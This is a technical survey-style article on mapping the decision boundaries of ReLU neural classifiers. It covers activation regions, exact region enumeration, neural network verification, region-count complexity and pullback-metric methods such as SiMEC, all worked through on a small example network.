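# Mapping the Decision Boundaries of Neural Classifiers, Compared with Adversarial Attacks, Saliency Maps and Counterfactual Explanations

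## Decision boundaries and what makes two inputs equivalent

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, exactly one label from a fixed set. These labels divide the space of all possible inputs into regions, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. Some researchers compute regions of inputs that the network treats alike. Others search for a small change that flips the label (an adversarial attack), score how much each feature of one input matters (a saliency map), or describe a change that would have led to a different decision (a counterfactual explanation). These methods all examine the same function, but their outputs support very different claims.

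### From an input to a label

An input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), for example the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) writes this as two steps: a function from inputs to logits, then an "argmax" that picks the class with the largest logit. The argmax discards how far apart the logits are, so logits of 3.1 and 3.0 give the same label as logits of 9 and −4. With two classes, A and B, the label depends only on f(x), which is A's logit minus B's, and the network predicts A if f(x) is positive.

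Many of the exact methods in this field apply to networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (the bias), and outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The unit is on if s is positive and off otherwise. A layer consists of many units, and a network stacks several layers. The final layer usually outputs weighted sums with no ReLU.

The only bend in a ReLU is at zero. So once it is known which units are on, each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs 0, and only multiplication and addition remain. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves the general statement: for each on/off pattern that some input produces, there is a matrix M and a vector c such that the output is Mx + c for all inputs with that pattern. (A function of this form is called affine.) With one hidden layer the formula is short.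 Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ those of the output layer, and D a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

F(x) = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which gives M = W₂DW₁ and c = W₂Db₁ + b₂.

The gradient of a single output lists its rate of change with respect to each input feature. For a network with several outputs, the gradients stack into a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per feature. Away from the bends, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is the matrix M for the current pattern. It stays constant while the pattern stays the same and can jump when a unit switches. At the switch itself, the derivative usually does not exist, and software uses a conventional value. A gradient is therefore exact within its own region, which may be tiny, but does not show how the output changes in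 neighboring regions.

### Distances and the boundary

"Small change" needs a measure of size, and three are common. Suppose one feature changes by 3 and another by 4. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, 5. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 4. All the inputs within L∞ distance ε of x form a box with sides of length 2ε, so every pixel of an image may shift by up to ε at once. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, note that L∞ and L1 are popular in verification because both lead to linear constraints.

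The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Lee and colleagues instead say that an input lies on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. These definitions are nearly equivalent. Logits change continuously with the input, so if one logit is strictly ahead at x, it stays ahead for all inputs close enough to x, and the label can only switch at a tie. But the label does not switch at every tie. If the difference between the two logits is f(x) = ReLU(x), the classes tie for every x ≤ 0, yet the label switches only at x = 0. In a trained network, a flat tie like this would require a coincidence in the weights.

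*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the decision boundary of a ReLU network as a collection of flat pieces joined along lower-dimensional faces. Each region of input space where every ReLU stays either on or off contains at most one piece for each pair of classes. The number of pieces and the way they fit together, rather than curvature, make the boundary hard to analyse.

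### Three ways for two inputs to be alike

An equivalence relation is a rule for calling two things alike that is reflexive (x is like x), symmetric (if x is like y, then y is like x) and transitive (if x is like y and y is like z, then x is like z). It splits a set into non-overlapping equivalence classes. The easiest way to define an equivalence relation is to pick any function and call two inputs alike when the function has the same value at both. A classifier supplies at least three candidates for this function.

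- **Same activation pattern:** the two inputs switch the same hidden units on and off. The equivalence classes are activation regions.
- **Same output:** the two inputs give exactly the same output values. The equivalence classes are level sets.
- **Same label:** the two inputs get the same predicted class. The equivalence classes are label regions.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to distinguish them. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, which equals |x| − 1. The network assigns label A if g(x) is positive and B otherwise.

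| Two inputs | Values of g | Same pattern? | Same output? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 and −2 | 1 and 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 and 2 | −0.5 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 and −3 | 1 and 2 | no | no | yes |

Two inputs with the same output always have the same label, because the label depends only on the output. Every level set therefore lies inside one label region, and having the same output is a finer relation than having the same label. It matters whether "output" means the logits or the probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit changes the logits but not the label or the probabilities that networks usually compute from them. Having the same activation pattern does not fit into this order. An activation region can contain inputs with different labels, such as 0.5 and 2, and one label region can spread over many activation regions.

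Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, work with classes of inputs that the network maps to the same output. The follow-up, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), also builds the set of inputs whose output falls anywhere in an interval from a to b. This coarser set is the one that matters for classification, because it is a label region when the interval covers all the values that lead to one label. *REALM* (2026) treats the exact partition into activation regions as too fine for people to interpret, since the number of regions can grow rapidly with depth. It merges them into a few larger regions that are easier to interpret, but on which the network is only approximately affine.

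Activation regions also need a convention for a unit whose sum is exactly zero. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives each input one pattern, so the regions are disjoint and cover the whole input space. Gokavarapu lets a unit at zero count as either on or off, so neighbouring regions share their common face. The network computes the same output either way, but only the first convention yields an equivalence relation, because under the second an input on a shared face belongs to two regions. Counting a unit at zero as off, as above, gives each input exactly one pattern. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) uses the term "pattern equivalence" in an unrelated sense, to compare whole sets of patterns after reordering the neurons in each layer, rather than individual inputs.

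The relation "close to x and with the same label" is not on the list because it is not transitive. Robustness research often uses sets of this sort, and for one fixed x the set is well defined. But suppose we call two inputs of g alike if they share a label and differ by at most 1. Then 2 is like 3, and 3 is like 4, but 2 is not like 4. The neighbourhoods of 2 and 3 overlap without being equal, so they cannot be classes of a partition. Allowing chains of short steps would make the relation transitive, but 2 would then be equivalent to 1,000, and equivalent inputs would no longer have to be close. A guarantee for the neighbourhood of one input therefore does not carry over to the neighbourhood of the next.

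### Label regions in several parts

The network g assigns label A to inputs below −1 or above 1, and label B to those in between. The region labeled A has two disconnected parts, so any continuous path from −2 to 2 passes through B. Two inputs can therefore share a label even when it is impossible to change one gradually into the other without the label changing along the way.

Whether a network can have disconnected decision regions depends partly on its width. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every label region is connected if no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it (with the input as the first layer), all weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The proof starts from the last hidden layer, where each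 label occupies a convex set, and pulls that set back to the input one layer at a time. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small positive number α instead of setting them to zero, meets the conditions. The proof doesn't cover plain ReLU, which has no inverse because it sends all negative sums to 0. Le and Phung (2019), in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*, studied the question for ReLU and other common activation functions.

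The theorem needs the width condition. The network g has one input and two hidden units, so its hidden layer is one unit too wide for the theorem. Switching to leaky ReLU is not enough, because the two units then add up to (1 − α)|x|, which still has a minimum at x = 0.

Practical image classifiers usually have layers that break the width condition, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) tried to construct paths within a region by drawing a straight line between two inputs with the same label and, where the line left the region, moving its midpoint back inside. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the regions. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that keeps that label throughout.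 All 6,000 loops they tried, across six ImageNet classifiers, passed this test. For randomly initialised networks on a smaller dataset, with the scores adjusted so that more than one class appears, only 877 of 1,520 loops passed.

This is decent evidence that trained label regions are connected, at least around the images sampled. The boundary could still run very close to each image, because a connected region can be thin. The evidence is also not proof, because the test checks labels only at sampled points, and for the smallest patches of surface only at the four corners, so it would miss a sliver of another label between the samples.

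### One input or all of them

Suppose an input x has label A. Finding one input within distance 0.1 of x that has another label, called a witness, proves that such inputs exist. Proving the opposite, that every input within that distance has label A, requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every input in a stated region. Testing individual inputs can refute this second claim by finding a witness, but it cannot prove the claim, however long the search, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, there are effectively infinitely many inputs to check.

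A verifier is a program that tries to settle claims of the second type. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as "A has the highest logit". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) writes the property as a margin, meaning that the logit of A minus any other logit must be above zero for every input in the region. The verifier can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown.

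A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier answers "holds", so a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Liu and colleagues define completeness slightly differently, requiring that the solver never returns "unknown" and that its "violated" answers are correct. They list termination, which means finishing in finitely many steps, as a separate property.

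Many fast verifiers give up completeness to save time. They compute a range that is sure to contain every output over a region but is wider than the exact range. Suppose f ranges from 0.2 to 3 over some region, and the verifier computes a range of −0.1 to 3.5. The label never changes there, but the verifier cannot prove this because its range includes negative values. An entirely positive range would have proved it. Boumazouza and colleagues call this kind of verification "sound but conservative".

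Checking a witness only requires running the network on it, but rounding can affect the result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted witnesses that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers re-ran each submitted input in a fixed software environment and required it to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the outputs met the conditions for a violation only up to a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. Because the true answer is generally unknown in advance, the burden of proof fell on the tool claiming a violation when tools disagreed.

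That rule makes sense because a violation comes with a counterexample to re-run, whereas a bare "holds" comes with nothing to check. Gokavarapu argues that a verifier should also export evidence for "holds" answers, in a form that a separate and much simpler program can check with exact arithmetic. In the simplest case, the evidence is a list of numbers by which to multiply the inequalities that a counterexample must satisfy. Suppose those inequalities are x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. Anyone can check this without trusting the program that found the multipliers.

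Three questions are worth asking about any method that studies a classifier: what it finds (an input, a region or a set of scores), what it guarantees and for which inputs, and how someone other than its author can check the output.

### The example network

The answers are easier to compare on a network small enough to work by hand. The example network has two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 3, and three hidden ReLU units:

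f(x₁, x₂) = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₂ − 1) + 8·ReLU(x₂ − 2)

The network gives A a logit of f and B a logit of 0. The label is A if f is positive and B otherwise, including at the tie where f = 0. The network is untrained, and its weights were chosen for convenience.

The starting point is p = (0.5, 0.75). The calculation goes unit by unit:

- The first unit receives 0.5, which is positive, so it is on and outputs 0.5.
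- The second receives 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so it is off and outputs 0.
- The third receives 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so it is off as well and outputs 0.

Hence f(p) = 2 − 0.5 − 4·0 + 8·0 = 1.5, and p has label A.

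## Splitting the input space of a ReLU network into exact linear pieces

At p, only the first hidden unit of the example network is on, so f = 2 − x₁ throughout p's activation region, where x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 1. A complete list of the regions, each with its affine formula, describes the network exactly. Researchers have computed such lists for networks with up to about ten inputs, and for two-dimensional slices through input spaces with thousands of dimensions.

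### Convex regions and bent hyperplanes

The inputs at which a first-layer hidden unit's sum equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The unit is active on one side of the hyperplane and inactive on the other, so fixing the state of every unit in the layer gives one linear inequality per unit. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex polyhedron, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

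The sums in the second layer depend on first-layer outputs, which have bends, so they are not affine over the whole input space. They are affine within each first-layer region, where the state of each second-layer unit again adds one linear inequality. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, carry this argument through all the layers. Assuming a particular pattern of on and off units gives an affine formula for each unit's sum. An input has that pattern exactly when the formula is positive for every unit that is on and at most zero for every unit that is off. If no input meets all these conditions, the pattern never occurs.

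N hidden units allow at most 2^N patterns, which is eight for the example network. But its third unit cannot be on while the second is off, because x₂ > 2 implies x₂ > 1. That removes two patterns and leaves six regions.

| Units 1, 2, 3 | Inputs | f | Area | Area with label A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| on, off, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 1 | 2 − x₁ | 3 | 2 |
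| off, on, off | x₁ ≤ 0, 1 < x₂ ≤ 2 | 6 − 4x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| on, on, off | x₁ > 0, 1 < x₂ ≤ 2 | 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ | 3 | 0.5 |
| off, on, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 2 | 4x₂ − 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| on, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 2 | 4x₂ − 10 − x₁ | 3 | 0.5 |

The dividing lines are straight here because there is only one hidden layer, but in deeper networks they bend. Suppose the first layer's outputs in some region are z = Mx + c, and a second-layer unit computes w·z + b. Within that region the unit switches where (wᵀM)x + w·c + b = 0, which is a flat piece. The neighboring region has a different M and c, so the piece there has a different slope, but the two pieces meet at the shared face because the unit's sum is continuous. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, call this folding, and note that the third layer's hyperplanes fold wherever they meet those of either earlier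 layer. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that a bent hyperplane can also cross itself or split into separate parts.

### Crossing facets from region to region

A facet is a face with one dimension less than the region itself, such as an edge of a polygon or a side of a cube. Crossing a facet normally switches exactly one unit. A program can therefore start from any input, record its pattern, find the facets of its region, and flip the matching unit for each facet to get the neighboring region's pattern. It keeps a queue of regions to process and a list of patterns already found, and stops when the queue is empty. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses this kind of search, as do Gaines and Bi.

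Finding the facets takes most of the work. Every hidden unit contributes an inequality, but many are redundant because the others imply them. To test an inequality, Gaines and Bi loosen its limit by 1 and solve a linear program that maximises its left-hand side subject to the loosened limit and the other inequalities. If the maximum exceeds the original limit, the inequality marks a facet.

The region containing p has the inequalities x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 2. Loosening x₂ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 2 lets x₂ rise to 2, so the second unit marks a facet, as does the first. Loosening x₂ ≤ 2 to x₂ ≤ 3 changes nothing, since x₂ ≤ 1 still applies, so flipping the third unit leads to no region. The search moves from p's region to the regions where f = 2 and f = 6 − x₁ − 4x₂. From the second of these it can cross x₂ = 2, and the queue is empty after six regions.

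With exact arithmetic, the search finds every region of positive volume. If it missed any, at least one missed region would share a facet with a visited region, because the domain is connected, and the search would have crossed that facet. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves completeness for its own version of the search with a similar argument.

If Vincent and Schwager's program is stopped early, the regions it has already found still have their correct formulas. The program can report an unsafe input as soon as it reaches one. It can also move finished regions out of memory and keep only their patterns.

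Flipping one unit fails if several units share a hyperplane, because crossing it switches all of them. Yarbrough and colleagues flip the whole group. They report that RPM gave incorrect results on two of their benchmark networks, in which many hyperplanes meet at the origin.

### Subdividing layer by layer

The alternative is to start with the whole domain as one piece and cut it layer by layer. The program first cuts along the hyperplanes of the first layer. For each resulting piece, it computes the first layer's affine map, uses it to translate the second layer's hyperplanes into the input space, and cuts the piece along them. It continues this way through the last hidden layer. In the example network, the line x₁ = 0 cuts the box into two pieces. The line x₂ = 1 cuts both, which makes four, and x₂ = 2 cuts only the upper two, which makes six.

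*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a polygon in a two-dimensional plane through the input space. Each hyperplane appears in the plane as a line. The program computes where the lines cross, treats the crossings and the segments between them as a graph, and identifies the regions as closed loops in that graph. Cutting a polygon with n lines creates at most on the order of n² regions, however many inputs the network has, so a slice stays manageable even when the full input space has too many regions to handle.

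Cutting region by region computes the same new corner once for each region that shares the edge, which can mean 2^(d−1) repetitions in d dimensions. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) cuts the edges instead. The program runs the network at every corner, and where a unit's sum has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, it uses linear interpolation to place a new corner where the sum is zero. For example, after x₁ = 0 has cut the box, one edge runs from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The second unit's sum is −1 at (0, 0) and 2 at (0, 3), so the new corner is a third of the way along, at (0, 1).

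Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, also builds the map from its corners, and records whether each unit's sum there is negative, zero or positive. At (0, 1) the record is (0, 0, −), because the first two units are at the threshold between on and off and the third is off. Replacing each zero with a plus or a minus gives the patterns of the four regions that meet at this corner. The zeros carry information that is missing from a list of on/off patterns, which does not determine how the regions fit together. Masden proves that two networks can have the same set of activation patterns but decision boundaries of different topology, so that neither boundary can be deformed into the other.

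### Reading off the decision boundary

Once each region has its formula, finding the boundary takes little extra work. With two classes, the boundary in each region consists of the points inside it where its formula f equals zero. Humayun and colleagues prove that these pieces together make up the whole boundary. With more classes, the boundary between two of them is where their logits are equal and no other logit is higher. A region can often be skipped after checking only its corners. An affine function on a bounded polyhedron takes its extreme values at the corners, so if f is positive at every corner, the boundary does not pass through the region.

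In the example network the region with f = 2 contributes nothing. The others give one segment each:

- 2 − x₁ = 0 gives the segment from (2, 0) to (2, 1).
- 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ = 0 gives the segment from (2, 1) to (0, 1.5).
- 6 − 4x₂ = 0 gives the segment from (0, 1.5) to (−1, 1.5).
- 4x₂ − 10 = 0 gives the segment from (−1, 2.5) to (0, 2.5).
- 4x₂ − 10 − x₁ = 0 gives the segment from (0, 2.5) to (2, 3).

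The segments in the lower half join into one line, (−1, 1.5)–(0, 1.5)–(2, 1)–(2, 0), and those in the upper half into another, (−1, 2.5)–(0, 2.5)–(2, 3). Both lines bend as described above because f = 0 behaves just like the switching surface of a unit in a second hidden layer. The lower line is level until x₁ = 0, where the first unit switches on and the line tilts. It turns vertical at x₂ = 1, where the second unit switches off.

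Label A covers two separate parts of the box, with a total area of 5 out of 12. The part below and to the left of the lower line has area 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and the part above the upper line has area 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The point p lies in the larger part and the input (−0.5, 2.75), where f = 1, lies in the smaller one, so every path between them inside the box passes through label B.

### From threshold units to millions of regions

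The idea predates the popularity of ReLU. Melnik and Pollack (1999) extracted decision regions with their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm (DIBA), which applies to threshold units. These output 1 if their summed input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network's output is constant within each region. The decision boundary can therefore only run along the hidden units' hyperplanes, whereas in a ReLU network it can also cut through a region. DIBA repeatedly intersects the hyperplanes to generate candidate corners and edges, then keeps those where the output changes from one side to the other.

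One of Melnik and Pollack's networks had 80 hidden units and had learned to tell points inside a circle of radius 1 from points outside. Near the origin, the map showed a roughly circular region. Zooming out showed further regions, at least 50 units away, where the network would misclassify inputs. Testing points near the circle would not have revealed these errors. Their largest examples had four inputs and 100 hidden units, and each network took less than ten seconds to analyse on a PC of the time.

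SplineCam can analyze much larger networks because it maps only a slice of the input space. For an untrained one-layer network with 8,002 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, Humayun and colleagues found 132,569 regions on one slice in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, they found roughly 1,000 regions in about seven minutes. They also sampled images from the decision boundary of a digit classifier. Some of the images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly look like a 3, which suggests the boundary is in the wrong place there.

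Hyperlyve covers the whole domain rather than a slice. Yarbrough and colleagues built it to prove that control systems are stable, which requires checking a condition in every region. It combines both algorithms by crossing facets within a region of one layer to find the regions of the next layer. Each region it finds becomes an independent task. Tasks from different parent regions never overlap, so many processor cores can work in parallel without a shared list of visited regions.

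The table gives times in seconds for five of the eight networks in their benchmark. Relucent is Gaines and Bi's tool, and the time limit was one hour.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | timeout | timeout | 77.6 |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
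| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander (game control) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | timeout | timeout | 940.2 |

Hyperlyve's reported speed-up of over 150 times comes from a comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM on the same network, and one of the older tools was faster than Hyperlyve on three of the eight networks, each with fewer than 1,000 regions. The 150-times figure therefore overstates the typical gain, but Hyperlyve was the only tool to finish the two largest networks.

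The networks in the benchmark have at most eight inputs. In separate stability experiments, Hyperlyve handled a network with ten inputs, 24 hidden units and 107 regions. The two eight-input networks in the table show that input dimension alone is a poor guide to difficulty. But even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and these results give no reason to expect full maps of ordinary image classifiers soon.

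### How many regions there are

If n hyperplanes are in general position (roughly, no two are parallel and no more than d meet at a point), they cut d-dimensional space into C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The example network has six because two of its lines are parallel. If d is at least n, the sum is 2^n, so every activation pattern occurs.

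According to Berzins, the maximum number of regions is polynomial in the network's width but exponential in its depth and in the input dimension. Actual networks have far fewer regions, but the number still grows exponentially with input dimension. Gaines and Bi enumerated the regions of trained networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, and found about 624,000 on average with four inputs and about 5 million with five. For a housing-price network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, they stopped after 8 million regions because a full enumeration was intractable. Berzins cites an earlier count for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden units. It had millions of regions, and counting them took tens of hours on a server.

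A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. Stargalla and colleagues first had to settle what to count, because they found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in the literature. Some researchers count every activation region, others count only those with positive volume, and others merge neighbouring regions that share an affine formula. By the convention used here, the network g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 from the first section has three activation regions, because both units are off at the single point x = 0. It has two if single points are not counted. For one small network with two inputs, the six definitions give counts ranging from 3 to 7. For the example network they all give 6, because its six formulas are all different.

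They then proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. #P is a class of counting problems, and a #P-hard problem has no polynomial-time solution unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Counting the cells into which hyperplanes divide space was already known to be #P-hard. Given any set of hyperplanes through the origin, the proof builds a network with one hidden layer and exactly one linear region per cell, so a fast way to count regions would also be a fast way to count cells.

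Deciding whether a ReLU network's function has more than one linear piece is easy with one hidden layer but NP-hard with two or more. With two or more, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of pieces to within an exponential factor. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out fast enumeration for particular networks, and Hyperlyve's results show that it is sometimes possible. Many questions about a network can also be answered without listing every piece. Branch-and-bound verifiers, for instance, split the domain only where they have to.

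Gaines and Bi study the graph that has one node per region and a link between any two regions that share a facet. They prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. Similarly, a box inside a grid has two neighbours along each axis, or 2d in total. The example network has six regions and seven shared facets, so the average is 14/6, or about 2.3, which is below the limit of 4.

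They also prove that the graph's diameter, the number of facets one must cross between the two regions furthest apart, is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. This is because a straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so the first layer divides the line into at most m + 1 stretches. On each stretch the second layer's sums are affine, so each second-layer unit switches at most once, and there are at most (m + 1)² stretches after two layers. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs. For the example network, the bound is 4 and the actual diameter is 3.

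The limit is loose in practice. For four layers of 16 units, the limit is 17⁴ = 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimated diameters between 70 and 80. Neither result makes it fast to list every region, because a program still has to visit each one.

### What a slice leaves out, and smooth activations

A SplineCam picture is exact within the plane it shows but doesn't show the boundary anywhere else. The same limit applies to a one-dimensional slice of the example network's input space, such as the horizontal line x₂ = 0.75 through p. The only boundary point on this line is at x₁ = 2, a distance of 1.5 from p, but moving straight up from p reaches the boundary at (0.5, 1.375), after only 0.625. The slice therefore overstates the distance to the boundary, and it also misses the second part of label A.

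Slices can also mislead about whether a region is connected. On the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, label A appears where x₂ is below 1.375 or above 2.625, with B in between. The two parts of A are separate in this network, but the slice would look the same if they were joined somewhere off the line. Separate stretches of one label on a slice are therefore no evidence against the finding that label regions in trained networks tend to be connected.

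The choice of plane also matters. Humayun and colleagues often run the plane through three training images, so every point on it is a weighted blend of the three, and most blends do not look like natural photographs. (A slice differs from a two-dimensional projection, which squeezes distant inputs together.) They tested 20 orientations around each of five images and found that the average region size hardly depended on the plane's orientation. This result supports using one slice to estimate how finely the network divides the space nearby, but not to estimate where the labels change.

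Splitting the input space into exact linear pieces requires activations made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value and max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values). With sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions, the gradient changes continuously, so there are generally no regions with a single affine formula, and the boundary is usually curved.

Networks with smooth activations can be handled by replacing the smooth function with a piecewise linear one. Humayun and colleagues did so for sines and cosines before training, with five straight pieces per period, so their map describes the network they trained. Melnik and Pollack trained with sigmoids and treated them as thresholds afterwards, so their maps are exact only for the altered network. Such a map can still support claims about the original network if the difference between the two networks' outputs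 is bounded. If the two versions of f never differ by more than 0.1, they give the same label wherever the replacement is above 0.1 or below −0.1, and only the strip in between is undecided. Balestriero and colleagues mention a probabilistic extension of the theory to some smooth activations, and say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers.

### Checking the map

The formulas are the easiest part to test. The test runs the network on a random input and compares the output with the affine formula for the region containing that input. At p, the formula 2 − x₁ gives 1.5, which agrees with the unit-by-unit calculation. SplineCam's software has a related check, which compares the network's normal output with the output of the software's matrix version of the network on random inputs. This catches a wrongly converted layer, but not a missing region.

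The other test is whether the regions form a tessellation as Vincent and Schwager define it, which means that together they cover the domain and any two overlap only in a set of zero volume. In the example network, the areas sum to 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 12, the area of the box. Overlaps are unlikely if each region comes from a different pattern, since an input has only one pattern, so gaps are the main risk. Volumes are slow to compute in higher dimensions. A faster test is to check that every facet inside the domain belongs to exactly two regions, whose formulas should agree along it. On x₂ = 1, for instance, 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ becomes 2 − x₁, which matches the neighbouring region's formula there. Sampling inputs and looking up their patterns in the list also helps, though it can easily miss a small gap.

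Rounding error tends to produce small gaps. Hyperlyve discards a candidate region if the radius of the largest ball inside it is below a set tolerance. The completeness proof does not account for this, so the search can miss a very thin region and any others it could reach only through that region. SplineCam does most of its calculations in double precision. Masden records which sums are zero when creating each corner, because checking later whether two finished regions touch is numerically unstable.

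For a network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units, the formula for hyperplanes in general position gives exactly 6,885 regions. Gaines and Bi found an average of 6,884.87 over several such networks, so at least one enumeration missed a region, most likely because of rounding. A missing region would hardly show in a picture, but it makes any proof meant to cover every input incomplete.

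## Tracing sets of inputs that give the same output

Listing every region of an ordinary image classifier is infeasible, but a program can start from one input and look for others with the same output. In p's activation region f = 2 − x₁, so moving up or down from p leaves f at 1.5 until x₂ reaches 1. These inputs form part of a level set. A network with thousands of inputs and only a few outputs has thousands of such directions at every point, and they lie in the null space of its Jacobian J.

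### The pullback metric

Suppose the input moves by a small displacement v. To first order the output changes by Jv, and the squared length of that change is

|Jv|² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix g = JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, has one row and one column per input feature. It measures the distance between inputs by how much the network's outputs differ, so two inputs are close under g if the network gives them similar outputs, even if the inputs look very different.

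An eigenvector of g is a direction v that g only scales, so that gv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. If v has length 1, then |Jv|² = λ, so the output changes at a rate of √λ per unit moved. If λ is zero, v is a null direction, and moving along it leaves the output unchanged to first order. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the number of outputs. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten logits therefore has at least 774 independent null directions at every image. If the outputs are probabilities, there are at least 775, because the ten probabilities sum to 1 and so only nine can vary freely.

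Unlike an ordinary metric, which gives every movement a positive length, g gives null directions a length of zero. Benfenati and Marta built their theory on this property. The length of a path under g equals the length of the path its outputs trace, so the output stays constant along any path of length zero. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) also uses pullback metrics, but to compare two networks.

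### SiMEC and SiMExp, line by line

The Singular Metric Equivalence Class algorithm (SiMEC) follows null directions to stay on a level set. The Singular Metric Exploration algorithm (SiMExp) follows the other eigenvectors to leave it. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, give this version:

1. Choose a starting input and a number of steps.
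2. At the current input, compute J and then g.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of g.
4. For SiMEC, pick at random an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. For SiMExp, pick one with a nonzero eigenvalue.
5. Set the step size to 1/√λmax for SiMEC or 2/√λmax for SiMExp, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue.
6. Move that far along the chosen eigenvector and go back to line 2.
7. After the last step, move any input that lies outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one.

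Line 4 needs a tolerance, because rounding rarely leaves an eigenvalue at exactly zero. It also doesn't specify the eigenvector's sign, and −v is an eigenvector whenever v is. An earlier version, in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, handles level sets that are curves and flips the sign whenever the new direction points backwards. Otherwise, the program can move back and forth over the same stretch.

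The default step size in line 5 is large. The output can change at a rate of at most √λmax, so a step of 1/√λmax in the steepest direction would change it by about 1, which is the full range if the outputs are probabilities. SiMEC moves in a null direction instead, but a direction that is null at the start of a long step may not be null further along. Benfenati and colleagues recommend a small step for SiMEC, although this slows exploration.

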